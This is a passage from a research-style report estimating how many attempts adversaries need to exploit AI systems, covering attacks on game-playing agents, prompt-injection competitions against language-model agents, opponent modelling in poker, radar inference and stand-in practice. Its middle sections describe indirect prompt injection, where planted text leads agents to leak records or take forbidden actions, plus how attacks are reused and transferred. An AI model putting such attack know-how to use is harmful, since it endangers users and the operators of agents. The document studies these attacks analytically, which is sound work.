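### Attacks on agents that act over time

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and one bad action often does little harm. Its situation also keeps changing, so the adversary can't retry the same moment unless it controls the simulator. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) consider it infeasible to query such an agent continuously (*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*). Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by searching for attacks somewhere other than on the target.

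Huang and colleagues' black-box attack needed no queries to the target. They trained other agents in the target's own simulator and calculated the harmful changes on those. In most of the four Atari games they tried, the target still did much worse under attack, though not as badly as when they had its weights. The attack grew weaker the less they knew about how the target had been trained.

Zhao and colleagues attacked an agent without querying it or using the training simulator. They recorded 500 episodes of the agent at work and trained a model to predict its next actions, with about 90% accuracy on average. They used that model to design changes to what the agent saw. The agent's score fell, but hardly more than when they added random noise of the same size.

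They suggest that random noise should be the baseline for all such attacks, which seems right. If noise lowers the score as much as the attack does, the 500 episodes did not help the adversary lower it.

The recordings were more useful for triggering a particular mistake. The adversary could often alter an action several steps later by changing a single observation, although how often depended on the game and the agent. The predictions got worse once an attack began, because the agent ended up in situations that it had never been in during the recordings.

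The most recent of these attacks is also the most demanding. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 40,000 recorded episodes to produce a series of coordinated changes. In the full-access test, the episodes came from the target. In the black-box test, they came from substitute agents, so the 40,000 episodes do not measure contact with the target. In Breakout, one agent's average score fell from 356 to 28 in the black-box test and to about 7 with full access.

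Their results for Qbert and Space Invaders are less reliable than the rest. Nearly all the average scores for these two games are identical to two decimal places with and without access to the target, which looks like a copying mistake.

More training episodes helped, but the gains slowed after about 35,000. The quality of the episodes mattered more. He et al. trained the network on 20,000 episodes in which an earlier attack had cut the target's score by over 80%, and its attacks reduced one agent's score in the game Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. When they used 20,000 episodes of mostly ineffective random attacks instead, the score fell only to 2,326.

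| Attack | Contact with the target beforehand | Practice elsewhere | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, black-box test | None | Agents trained in the same simulator | Large drops in most games |
| Qu and colleagues | None, but up to 400 queries per attacked frame during play | None | Breakout score from 224 to 13.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 episodes watched | A model trained on those episodes | About the same drop as random noise |
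| He and colleagues, black-box test | None | 40,000 episodes with substitute agents | Breakout score from 356 to 28 |

The two attacks also do their work at different times. Qu and colleagues' adversary searches during the game, which has to wait for the search to finish. The attack by He and colleagues does its work in advance, after which its network needs about two milliseconds per frame.

In all four cases, the adversary intercepted each frame before the agent saw it and replaced it with an altered one. To do this to a drone, an adversary would have to break into the link between the drone's camera and its computer, and someone who can do that may have simpler ways to stop the drone.

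A physical opponent can only change the scene. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a pilot who studies recordings of an enemy aircraft to find a better way to evade it. But a pilot can't add noise to the enemy's input, so their experiments don't test this example. Huang and colleagues suggest that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car, but they didn't test this either.

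### What these attacks need from a fielded system

Query attacks require the adversary to repeat inputs almost exactly. HopSkipJump queries the target model with well over a thousand versions of one image, which often differ by less than a camera could record. Outdoors, the light, distance and angle vary far more than this between any two encounters.

An attack can tolerate some randomness in the answers. If one answer in five is wrong, the averaging step in HopSkipJump still finds the right direction, but it needs about 2.8 times as many checks for the same precision. The halving step is less reliable, because one wrong answer sends it to the wrong half of the line. If the conditions drift, the adversary is no longer testing the same image.

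The adversary also has to see the model's output, because even a decision-based attack needs the label after every query. A drone doesn't reveal its labels, so the adversary has to guess them from how it moves. If the drone turns away, it may have misclassified a tank as a truck, or its battery may have been low.

Finally, the model has to stay the same throughout the search. At one encounter a day, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would take almost five years, and RayS's 328 would take about eleven months. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that attackers have time to search because developers freeze models after validation, but few military systems are likely to go five years without an update.

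Capturing a system removes most of these obstacles. Debenedetti and colleagues note that decision-based attacks also suit an attacker who has the device but can't read the model inside it, such as a phone's face lock or a self-driving system. In a laboratory, the adversary could feed the system the same image a thousand times, read the result and keep the system from updating. The adversary would still have to make the altered image work in front of a real camera, and hope that the rest of the fleet runs the same model.

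## How many attempts do attacks on language-model agents take?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads text and decides which software tools to use, for example to send an email, edit a file or place an order. Companies already use such agents. Thousands of outsiders have attacked them in public competitions, and the organisers counted the attempts.

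In a direct attack, the adversary is the user and types to the agent. In an indirect attack, also called indirect prompt injection, the adversary plants text in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page.

### What the competitions counted

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make the agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, didn't know which model they were attacking, and got immediate feedback.

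Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. Every model eventually broke its rules in every scenario. Automatic judges decided most cases and made some mistakes. For example, one participant got credit for making an agent write French when the agent had only repeated the word "week-end" 100 times.

Zou and colleagues also give success rates per session, which can include several attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

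Gray Swan later ran a second competition, limited to indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. The overall success rate was still close to that of the first competition, but it varied widely between models.

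In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results from a one-week contest that Gray Swan had hosted on 11 new scenarios. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which limited repeats and probably lowered the success rates.

| Competition and target | Success per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, all 22 models | 3.4% | 29 |
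| Second competition, all 13 models | 3.2% | 31 |
| Second competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Second competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 200 |
| 2026 contest, weakest model | 14.29% | 7 |
| 2026 contest, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | about 530 |

### Finding an attack and reusing one

The figure of 29 attempts per success combines attempts to find exploits with attempts to reuse them. The 22 models and 44 scenarios allowed at most 968 combinations, so at least 61,000 of the 62,000 successes repeated something that a participant had already achieved against the same model in the same scenario. The prizes also rewarded the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked.

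Counting the scenarios in which a model failed at least once gives a better idea of how many attempts it takes to find an exploit. Participants in the second competition made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or about 920 attempts for each scenario broken. This figure is rough because some attempts came after somebody had already broken the scenario, and others targeted the 24 scenarios that nobody broke.

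Reusing a known attack takes far fewer attempts. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from their competition to make the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Each replay, which they call a query, is a complete run of the agent on a task, so it is closer to an episode. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 to 100 queries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

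Those low numbers depend on the 1.8 million earlier attempts. The benchmark measures how quickly an adversary who already has a good collection of attacks will succeed, and excludes the work of building that collection.

In the second competition, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, and for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. Someone who already had the participants' successful attacks on Opus 4.5 would therefore need about two attempts per success.

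Many attacks also worked on models they had not been designed for, but how often they did depended on which model they had first worked on. The benchmark's 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in the earlier competition, and found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues say the transfer rates may be inflated because participants in the second competition could adapt a working attack from one model to another.

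Some attacks also needed only small changes to work in a new scenario. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The effort of finding one attack can therefore produce successes against many targets, and the average number of attempts per success doesn't show how many of those successes came from a single idea.

### How the success curves have moved

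When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on how they tested it. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rate rose with the number of attempts. Most of the published curves therefore come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, often with Gray Swan's help.

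On the ART benchmark, most models in the original tests failed in nearly every scenario within ten attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Rates for competing models went as high as 92%.

Three months later, Anthropic put the 100-attempt figure for the same model at 16.5%. The new figure covered only indirect attacks, and Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected errors in the grading. On the revised test, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8%, or 21.7% when it reasoned at length before acting.

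By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the ART benchmark because its models were at or near the best possible score. It now uses 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was:

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
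| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 43.9% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

A model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, using Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. With the model reasoning at length, 200 attempts per scenario produced no successes. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of Shade and reported in February 2026 that it succeeded on 28% of single attempts and, given 200 attempts, in 78.6% of scenarios. The model and the number of attempts were the same, so a search can fail because the attacker is too weak, even when the model is vulnerable.

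Results can also differ sharply between tasks. Anthropic reports that the replayed attacks had a success rate of only 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 after 15 attempts. But in a test with a web browser, attacks written by professionals succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios within ten attempts. None succeeded once Anthropic turned on safeguards that inspect what the model reads and block dangerous actions.

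### Why the attempts are not independent

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula for repeated tries would predict the success rate after any number of attempts from the single-attempt rate. The published figures are well below that prediction. In the table, the replay rows use the curves above, and the coding rows come from tests in which Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In those tests, Anthropic let the models reason at length and turned off extra safeguards.

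| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, replayed attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, replayed attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | almost 100% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
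| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.31% | 200 | 46% | 18% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but far off at 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. This variation also slowed the rise in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 is an extreme case. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. Each attempt in that scenario had about a 7.5% chance of success, so 39 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Every attempt in the other 13 scenarios failed, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the observed rate in any scenario. However, 200 failures in a scenario can't rule out a success rate of up to about 1.5%.

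An adversary that knows only the average rate may therefore misjudge its chances and either give up too early on a weak target or keep trying one it will never break.

Attempts can also fail together because the attacks are similar. A model that has learned to ignore one version of an attack will probably ignore many of the others, so 100 variations on one idea can be much less likely to include a successful attack than 100 different ideas.

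In live competitions, people learn as they go, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly linearly with attempts, as they would if every attempt had the same chance. But for several models, the success rate increased partway through, possibly because participants had found an effective attack and begun to reuse it. The totals also include repeated successes in the same scenario, so they don't show that participants succeeded in new scenarios at a steady rate.

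### How far the rates apply to weapons

A weapon may not have the weakness that these attacks exploit. The attacks work by getting a language model to treat text it reads as instructions, but a drone guided by an image classifier doesn't take instructions from what it sees. Their success rates are therefore poor estimates for such a drone, even if the gap between discovering an exploit and using it turns out to be similar.

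Text reaches the model exactly as the adversary wrote it, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks word for word on the same model, many failed. An adversary acting in front of a camera would face that uncertainty as well as changing physical conditions.

Participants in the second competition could also read the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

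Retries were cheap as well. Zou and colleagues put the cost of running the models for their transfer experiments at around $1,000.

An adversary can plant text on a public web page and reach every agent that reads it, so one page may produce thousands of attempts against different systems. By contrast, a military force trying to exploit a drone generally has to encounter one for each attempt.

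## What can an adversary learn by watching and probing in live encounters?

An adversary without a copy of the target can still learn from real encounters. Watching passively shows only how the target behaves in situations that happen to arise. The adversary can also probe, creating a situation to see how the target responds. This can expose weaknesses that rarely show up unprompted.

### Estimating behaviour from observations

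In opponent modelling, the adversary usually starts with a set of ways the target might behave and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities after each observation and then plays the best response to its current estimate.

Suppose a patrol robot follows one of two rules when it meets an unexpected obstacle. Under a cautious rule, it turns back 80% of the time, and under a bold rule 30% of the time. The adversary thinks at first that there is a 30% chance the robot is cautious. If the robot then turns back once, Bayes' rule gives

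P(cautious | turned back) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 = 53%

The same calculation applies to each later observation.

| Times the robot has turned back | Chance that it is cautious | Chance that it turns back next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 53% | 57% |
| 2 | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | 89% | 75% |

If one tactic works only when the robot turns back and another only when it carries on, the first observation is enough to change the adversary's best tactic. The adversary can choose between them using only the last column. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) cites a theorem that a strategy's expected payoff against a range of possible opponents equals its payoff against their weighted average.

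Collecting three observations may take three encounters or hundreds. If the robot meets an unexpected obstacle on one patrol in 100, an adversary that only watches will need about 300 patrols to see it happen three times, while one that puts an obstacle in the robot's way needs three patrols. Patrols without an obstacle leave the probabilities at 30% and 70%, because the robot would behave the same way on them under either rule.

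The method also depends on the set containing the right rule. In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. The learner considers only three possible opponents, and the closest of them plays rock half the time. The learner's estimate of how often the opponent plays rock never reaches 80%, however many rounds it watches.

The learner's model still leads it to the right move, paper. Paper wins 0.7 points a round against the real opponent, more than the 0.3 the model predicts. An adversary can therefore do well with a poor model as long as the model's errors don't change which response looks best.

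The learner does worse in Ganzfried's other example, where the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which is the average of the learner's three candidates. With enough data, the learner still converges on a single candidate, which plays rock 20% of the time and the other moves 40% each. It then plays scissors every time, which makes it completely predictable. Its model predicts a gain of 0.2 points a round, but it wins nothing on average.

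A candidate list speeds up learning, but an adversary can do without one. If it can see every choice the target makes and the situation behind it, it can count how often the target takes each action in each situation. These frequencies approach the true ones as the counts grow. In poker, though, a player who folds usually doesn't show their cards, so an observer doesn't know which hand led to the fold. Ganzfried proposes a method that handles this missing information and eventually finds the opponent's true strategy. This requires that the opponent's strategy doesn't change, that different strategies produce distinguishable observations, and that play keeps reaching the relevant situations.

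An adversary watching a drone has the same difficulty as the poker player, since it sees the drone's movements but not what prompted them.

### How many hands it takes to exploit a poker program

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how well this kind of modelling works in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded how often each target program folded, called or raised in each situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. To make the calculation feasible, they treated similar hands as identical, which cut the game from about 10^18 states to 6.45 billion.

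The experiments typically used 5 million hands per target and got reasonable results with as few as 1 million. At one hand a minute without a break, a million hands would take almost two years.

The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a small bet won per hand. A player that folds every hand loses 750.

| Player | Against PsOpti4 | Against PsOpti6 | Against A60 | Against A80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
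| Counter built for PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 |
| Counter built for PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 |
| Counter built for A60 | −442 | −499 | 2,170 | −701 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 |

Each counter beats its own target by far more than the near-equilibrium program does. That program plays close to the minimax strategy and doesn't try to exploit anyone. But the counters lose to all the other programs shown. A60 is so weak that it loses almost three times as much to its own counter as it would by folding every hand, yet it beats the counters built for the other programs.

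A small change in the target can make a counter less effective. Two of the other programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The counter built for the first won 75 from the second, about 30% less than the counter built for the second did. An adversary that studies one version of a system could lose a similar share of its advantage after a minor update, or more after a large one.

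When an adversary has seen fewer hands, relying on its model of the opponent can be worse than ignoring it. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested counters based on 100 to 1 million hands of a program like Orange, an overly aggressive player. With fewer than 100,000 hands, the more a counter relied on its model, the less it won and the more exploitable it became, and it did worse than an equilibrium strategy.

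This happens because a best response exploits every apparent weakness, including those that are only errors in the model. If the target has faced a certain raise once and folded, its recorded folding rate is 100%, so the counter bluffs there every time. The model also needs a default for situations the target never faced, and Johanson and Bowling's default was that the target would call.

The number of hands needed also depends on how weak the target is. In similar tests, counter-strategies to a very weak program won after 10,000 hands of data, while counter-strategies to a near-equilibrium program needed 600,000 just to break even.

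Luck makes it hard even to tell whether a counter is working. When strong programs play each other, the standard deviation of the result of a single hand is about 6,000 in the same units. Johanson and Bowling's target was exploitable for at most 28 in the simplified game. At that margin, an adversary would have to play about 176,000 hands before its average winnings exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. Against A60, where the margin is 2,170, about 30 hands would be enough if results varied as much.

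### Why watching can miss the weakness

The target's opponent in the recorded games greatly affected how useful those games were for building a counter. Johanson and Bowling compared a million hands of the target playing itself with a million hands of it playing Probe, a simple program that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. The existing method could build a useful counter from the hands against Probe but not from the self-play hands.

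Self-play shows the target only in the situations it normally reaches, but a counter works by leading the target into other situations. Probe plays poker very badly, but it keeps hands going and pushes the target into every line of betting that the target will accept.

A target may also behave differently from one encounter to the next. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He et al., 2016) used a simple soccer game in which the opponent chose at random before each game whether to attack or only defend. A learner trained only against the defensive mode averaged 0.50 points a game against it but −0.27 against the attacking mode. Another learner trained against both modes and used the opponent's observed moves. It averaged 0.49 against the defensive mode and 0.87 against the attacking mode, close to the best specialist results for each. Similarly, an adversary that has watched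 a drone only on peacetime patrols could be unprepared for how it behaves in wartime.

Johanson and Bowling's solution was to trust the model only where there was enough data. For a situation the adversary has seen n times, one version of their method assumes that the target follows the model with probability

P_max · min(n/10, 1)

where P_max is the greatest confidence the adversary is willing to have. The rest of the time, the method assumes that the target makes the most damaging choice available. With this rule, even self-play data produced useful counters, although data from games against Probe was still better. Counters based on 100 or 1,000 hands no longer did much harm, but they hardly won more than equilibrium play.

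Those hands also gave the learner more information than a live adversary would normally have, because Johanson and Bowling's data included both players' cards in every hand, even when someone folded.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

An adversary can also hedge against errors in its model of the opponent. Johanson and colleagues' earlier method, "restricted Nash response", assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays to do the most damage. The method gives an equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. Johanson and colleagues found that values of p in between could greatly reduce the worst-case loss while giving up only a little of the gain against the model.

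*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can exploit an opponent's mistakes and still guarantee itself at least the value of the game, V, on average. This is possible when the opponent gives "gifts", which are mistakes that lose points even against an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent has given away three points in expectation, not counting points lost to bad luck, the player can risk up to three points on an exploit and still be sure of V overall.

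In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each move at random a third of the time is guaranteed to break even on average. It earns no more than that against an opponent that always plays rock, so this opponent gives no gifts. Playing paper every time would win, but the player would lose if the opponent switched to scissors. The player can't exploit this opponent without giving up the guarantee of breaking even.

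Restricting an adversary to safe play protects it against targets that fake a weakness. For example, a target could lose a few low-stakes encounters on purpose to draw the adversary into a high-stakes one. But a safe adversary has to wait for gifts, meaning moves by the target that give up value, so it learns and profits more slowly.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) notes that these methods have worked mainly in small games where the equilibrium is known. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, under which adapting to an opponent must not make a strategy more exploitable than it would be without adapting. This is easier to apply to large games because the starting strategy doesn't have to be perfect. Military encounters have no known equilibrium, so the looser standard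 seems closer to what a commander could use. The commander would avoid any adaptation that would leave the force worse off than its usual tactics if the model of the opponent is wrong.

### Practising on other opponents first

Learning can be much faster if the adversary has already practised on many other opponents. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, trained a neural network to adapt quickly to opponents it had never met. During training, the network plays a few games against an opponent O and adjusts its weights θ to do better:

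θ_O = θ − α · ∇L_O(θ)

L_O is the network's loss against O, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Training changes the original weights θ so that the adjusted weights θ_O do well across many opponents. It therefore finds starting weights that a small adjustment can improve a lot, even if they aren't especially good before the adjustment.

The choice of practice opponents also matters. Wu and colleagues generated some that were hard to exploit even after the network had adapted to them, and others that played as differently from one another as possible.

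In testing, the network made three adjustments for each new opponent. In training, it sampled 20 games per opponent. If it also played 20 games before each adjustment in testing, it needed about 60 games to adapt. Wu and colleagues compared it with a learner that also made three adjustments but built an explicit model of the opponent. The table gives average winnings per game in Leduc poker.

| Opponent | L2E | Explicit model |
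|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.01 |
| Plays according to the strength of its hand | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Near equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.36 |
| Can see both players' cards | −1.15 | −1.82 |

L2E won most from the opponent with the simplest habit. It won nothing from the near-equilibrium opponent, which has almost no weakness to find, and lost to the opponent that could see L2E's cards. In a game with only six cards, 60 rounds were enough for L2E to adapt to an obvious habit.

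L2E played far more games in training, at least 240,000 before it met any of the test opponents. Training ran for 300 rounds, with 40 opponents a round and 20 games against each. None of these games involved the target, so a real adversary would need computing time for them but no live encounters. This works only if the practice opponents resemble the target closely enough, and an adversary may not know whether they do.

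More recent methods need only a handful of games, at least when the other player is cooperative. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent for Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. The agent improved over its first 15 episodes with unfamiliar partners and then maintained its performance. It used the earlier episodes as context, without changing its weights. But a partner has no reason to hide how it plays, and adapting to an opponent that does may take more than 15 episodes.

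Language models can also stand in for the opponent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), one language model reads the record of earlier rounds in a repeated negotiation and role-plays the opponent, so the negotiator can try out an offer before making it. This avoids repeated retraining, which takes too much data for live use. But when the model's prediction of the opponent's response is uncertain, it tends to favour the negotiator. An adversary with the same bias would overestimate its chances in the situations it knew least about.

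*SOM* (2026) describes a broader trend in this direction, including methods that generate varied practice opponents and methods that learn from recorded play before facing a new opponent. Most of this work reduces the number of games needed against the target by adding training elsewhere.

### What human players found in a few games

People have found weaknesses in strong game-playing agents within a few games. In August 2017, OpenAI presented a program that played a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. According to OpenAI's account, *More on Dota 2* (2017), the professional player Pajkatt won one of his three games against it with an unusual choice of items. OpenAI added that choice to the program's training, and within days the program beat another professional ten times in a row.

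OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the program and try to beat it by any means. Some got the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the program's tower fell. Others bought items that made them faster than the program at the start. A few very good players outfought it early on, which shows skill, not an exploit in the sense used here. Finding the other two methods took many people at most the thousand or so games they played between them.

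The later program OpenAI Five, which controlled a full team of five, was harder to beat. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it online for a few days. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, or about one in 173, to 29 different teams. At least 16 of those 29 teams won only once, so most of the winners showed no sign of a repeatable method.

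Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player of the strategy game StarCraft II, needed only a few games to find a weakness in DeepMind's program AlphaStar. In December 2018 he lost five games, each to a different version of the program. In a live match the next month, he beat a newer version that had to move its view around the map as a person does. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of the program's base and withdrew them when its army came back to defend. The program responded the same way each time, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

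MaNa could test the program's response several times within that one game, so the game gave him much more information than a single win or loss would. StarCraft players already knew that raids can tie down an army, so he only had to find out that this program handled them badly. His knowledge of StarCraft gave him a short list of things to try, much as training on other opponents did for L2E.

The weaknesses were also simple, and a player could see straight away that a trick had worked, even without knowing why. Because the one-on-one Dota program didn't learn between games, a method one visitor found would work for the next.

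These successes are easier to remember than the failures. More than 99% of the teams that played OpenAI Five never beat it, and KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of public play.

### Inferring what a radar believes

A radar tracks an aircraft by combining noisy measurements into an estimate of the aircraft's position, then uses that estimate to decide where to look next. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate Your Adversary's Capabilities?*, study the reverse problem, in which the aircraft knows its own position, sees the radar's actions, and tries to work out the radar's estimate and how accurate the radar's sensor is. They call this "inverse filtering" and propose it for "counter-autonomous" systems, which try to predict and guard against an autonomous opponent.

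The idea is easiest to see with a single coordinate. Let x_k be the aircraft's true position at step k, v_k the error in the radar's measurement, and e_k the radar's estimate. A simple tracker updates its estimate by

e_k = (1 − K) · e_{k−1} + K · (x_k + v_k)

The gain K, between 0 and 1, is the weight the radar gives to a new measurement. The aircraft knows x_k but not v_k. If it can also observe an action that depends on the radar's estimate e_k, such as where the radar points its beam, it can use an ordinary tracking filter to estimate e_k.

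Suppose the radar's estimate starts at 0, the aircraft moves to 100 metres, and the beam then points at 60 metres. The aircraft would estimate K at 0.6. If the radar also expects the aircraft's position to drift at random with variance Q per step, and K has settled to a constant value, the variance R of its measurement error is

R = Q · (1 − K) / K²

With K = 0.6, R is about 1.1 times Q.

Probing makes this much faster. If the beam shows the radar's estimate exactly, the relative error in K after n observations is about σ/(d·√n), where σ is the typical measurement error and d is how far the aircraft is from the radar's previous estimate. With a measurement error of 10 metres, one move of 100 metres gives K to within about 10%. Moves of 10 metres would take 100 observations for the same accuracy. But if the jump is very large, a real tracker may treat the new position as a different object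 and ignore it.

Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy also work out how the aircraft should move to learn as much as possible about the radar's sensor from its responses. Their method assumes that the aircraft knows the general form of the radar's tracker and how the tracker's estimates lead to actions. The radar's rule must also stay the same, and the aircraft must be able to detect the radar's actions. They tested the method in simulations, so it could be much less accurate against a real radar.

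Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goals from its choices. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies it to test whether a radar is making the best use of limited resources towards some goal. The test comes from economics, where a shopper's choices at different prices can show whether the shopper has consistent preferences. An aircraft can similarly change its movements to make some of the radar's options use more of its resources than others.

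Let α_t be the list of "prices" at probe t and β_t the radar's response, with a total cost α_t · β_t of at most 1. The responses fit some consistent goal if there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of probes s and t,

u_s − u_t − λ_t · α_t · (β_s − β_t) ≤ 0

Two responses can be enough to rule out a consistent goal. Suppose a radar divides its effort between two objects, A and B. In the first probe, a unit of effort on B uses 1 unit of the radar's budget and a unit on A uses 0.5, and the radar puts its whole budget into B. In the second, these amounts are swapped and it puts its whole budget into A. The first response shows that the radar prefers a unit on B to a unit on A, since a unit on A would have used half as much of the budget. The second shows the opposite. No fixed goal under which more effort on either object is better can explain both responses.

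More probes narrow the range of goals the radar might have, but no number of responses can prove that it has a particular goal, because many goals may fit the same choices. If the observations are noisy, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues replace the exact test with a statistical one and choose probes that make mistakes less likely.

An adversary that correctly estimates a radar's gain or goals can predict how the radar is likely to respond, but it still has to find a response it can exploit.

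### Stopping robotaxis in San Francisco

In July 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping Cruise and Waymo driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. NPR reported that August that a car with a cone on it stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The activists were protesting against the expansion of these services and encouraged others to place cones too, while Waymo called the tactic vandalism.

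They didn't need a copy of the software, a model of the cars' behaviour or any technical training. It is unclear how many tries it took to discover the method, but each would have needed only a cone and a stationary car. For months, residents had been seeing driverless cars stall in traffic, so they had reason to expect that something unusual might stop one.

The method probably worked because the cars were cautious. Stopping is usually safest when something unexpected is on a car, so the companies couldn't simply have their cars ignore such objects. An owner that knows about a weakness may therefore be slow to fix it if the behaviour behind it also prevents accidents.

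The activists had advantages that few adversaries of a military system would have. The cars drove on public streets every day, stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them, and didn't defend themselves. The activists could also post videos of successful attempts for others to copy.

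## Can the adversary practise on a stand-in?

An adversary with limited access to the target may be able to practise on a similar agent. It obtains or trains this stand-in, searches for exploits against it in as many episodes as its computers can run, and then tests the most successful ones on the target. Testing whether an exploit carries over takes far fewer engagements with the target than searching for one there.

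An invented example shows how practising on a stand-in can reduce the number of engagements an adversary needs with the target. Suppose the adversary has 1,000 candidate tactics, ten of which always work on the target while the rest never do. If it tries them on the target at random, it needs about 67 engagements for an even chance of finding one that works. Suppose instead that it first tries them all on a stand-in, where nine of the ten effective tactics work, along with 5% of the useless ones. About 59 tactics work on the stand-in, and trying those on the target at random gives a roughly even chance of success within four engagements. If only 1% of the useless tactics work on the stand-in, the chance is nearly even on the first engagement.

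But 50 of the 59 tactics that beat the stand-in fail on the target. Searching for tactics that beat the stand-in also finds faults that only the stand-in has, so the results tend to be too optimistic. The size of this bias depends on how the adversary obtained the stand-in. The adversary can train one on recordings of the target, train one without any contact with the target, or use a publicly available relative of the target.

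### Learning from the target's behaviour

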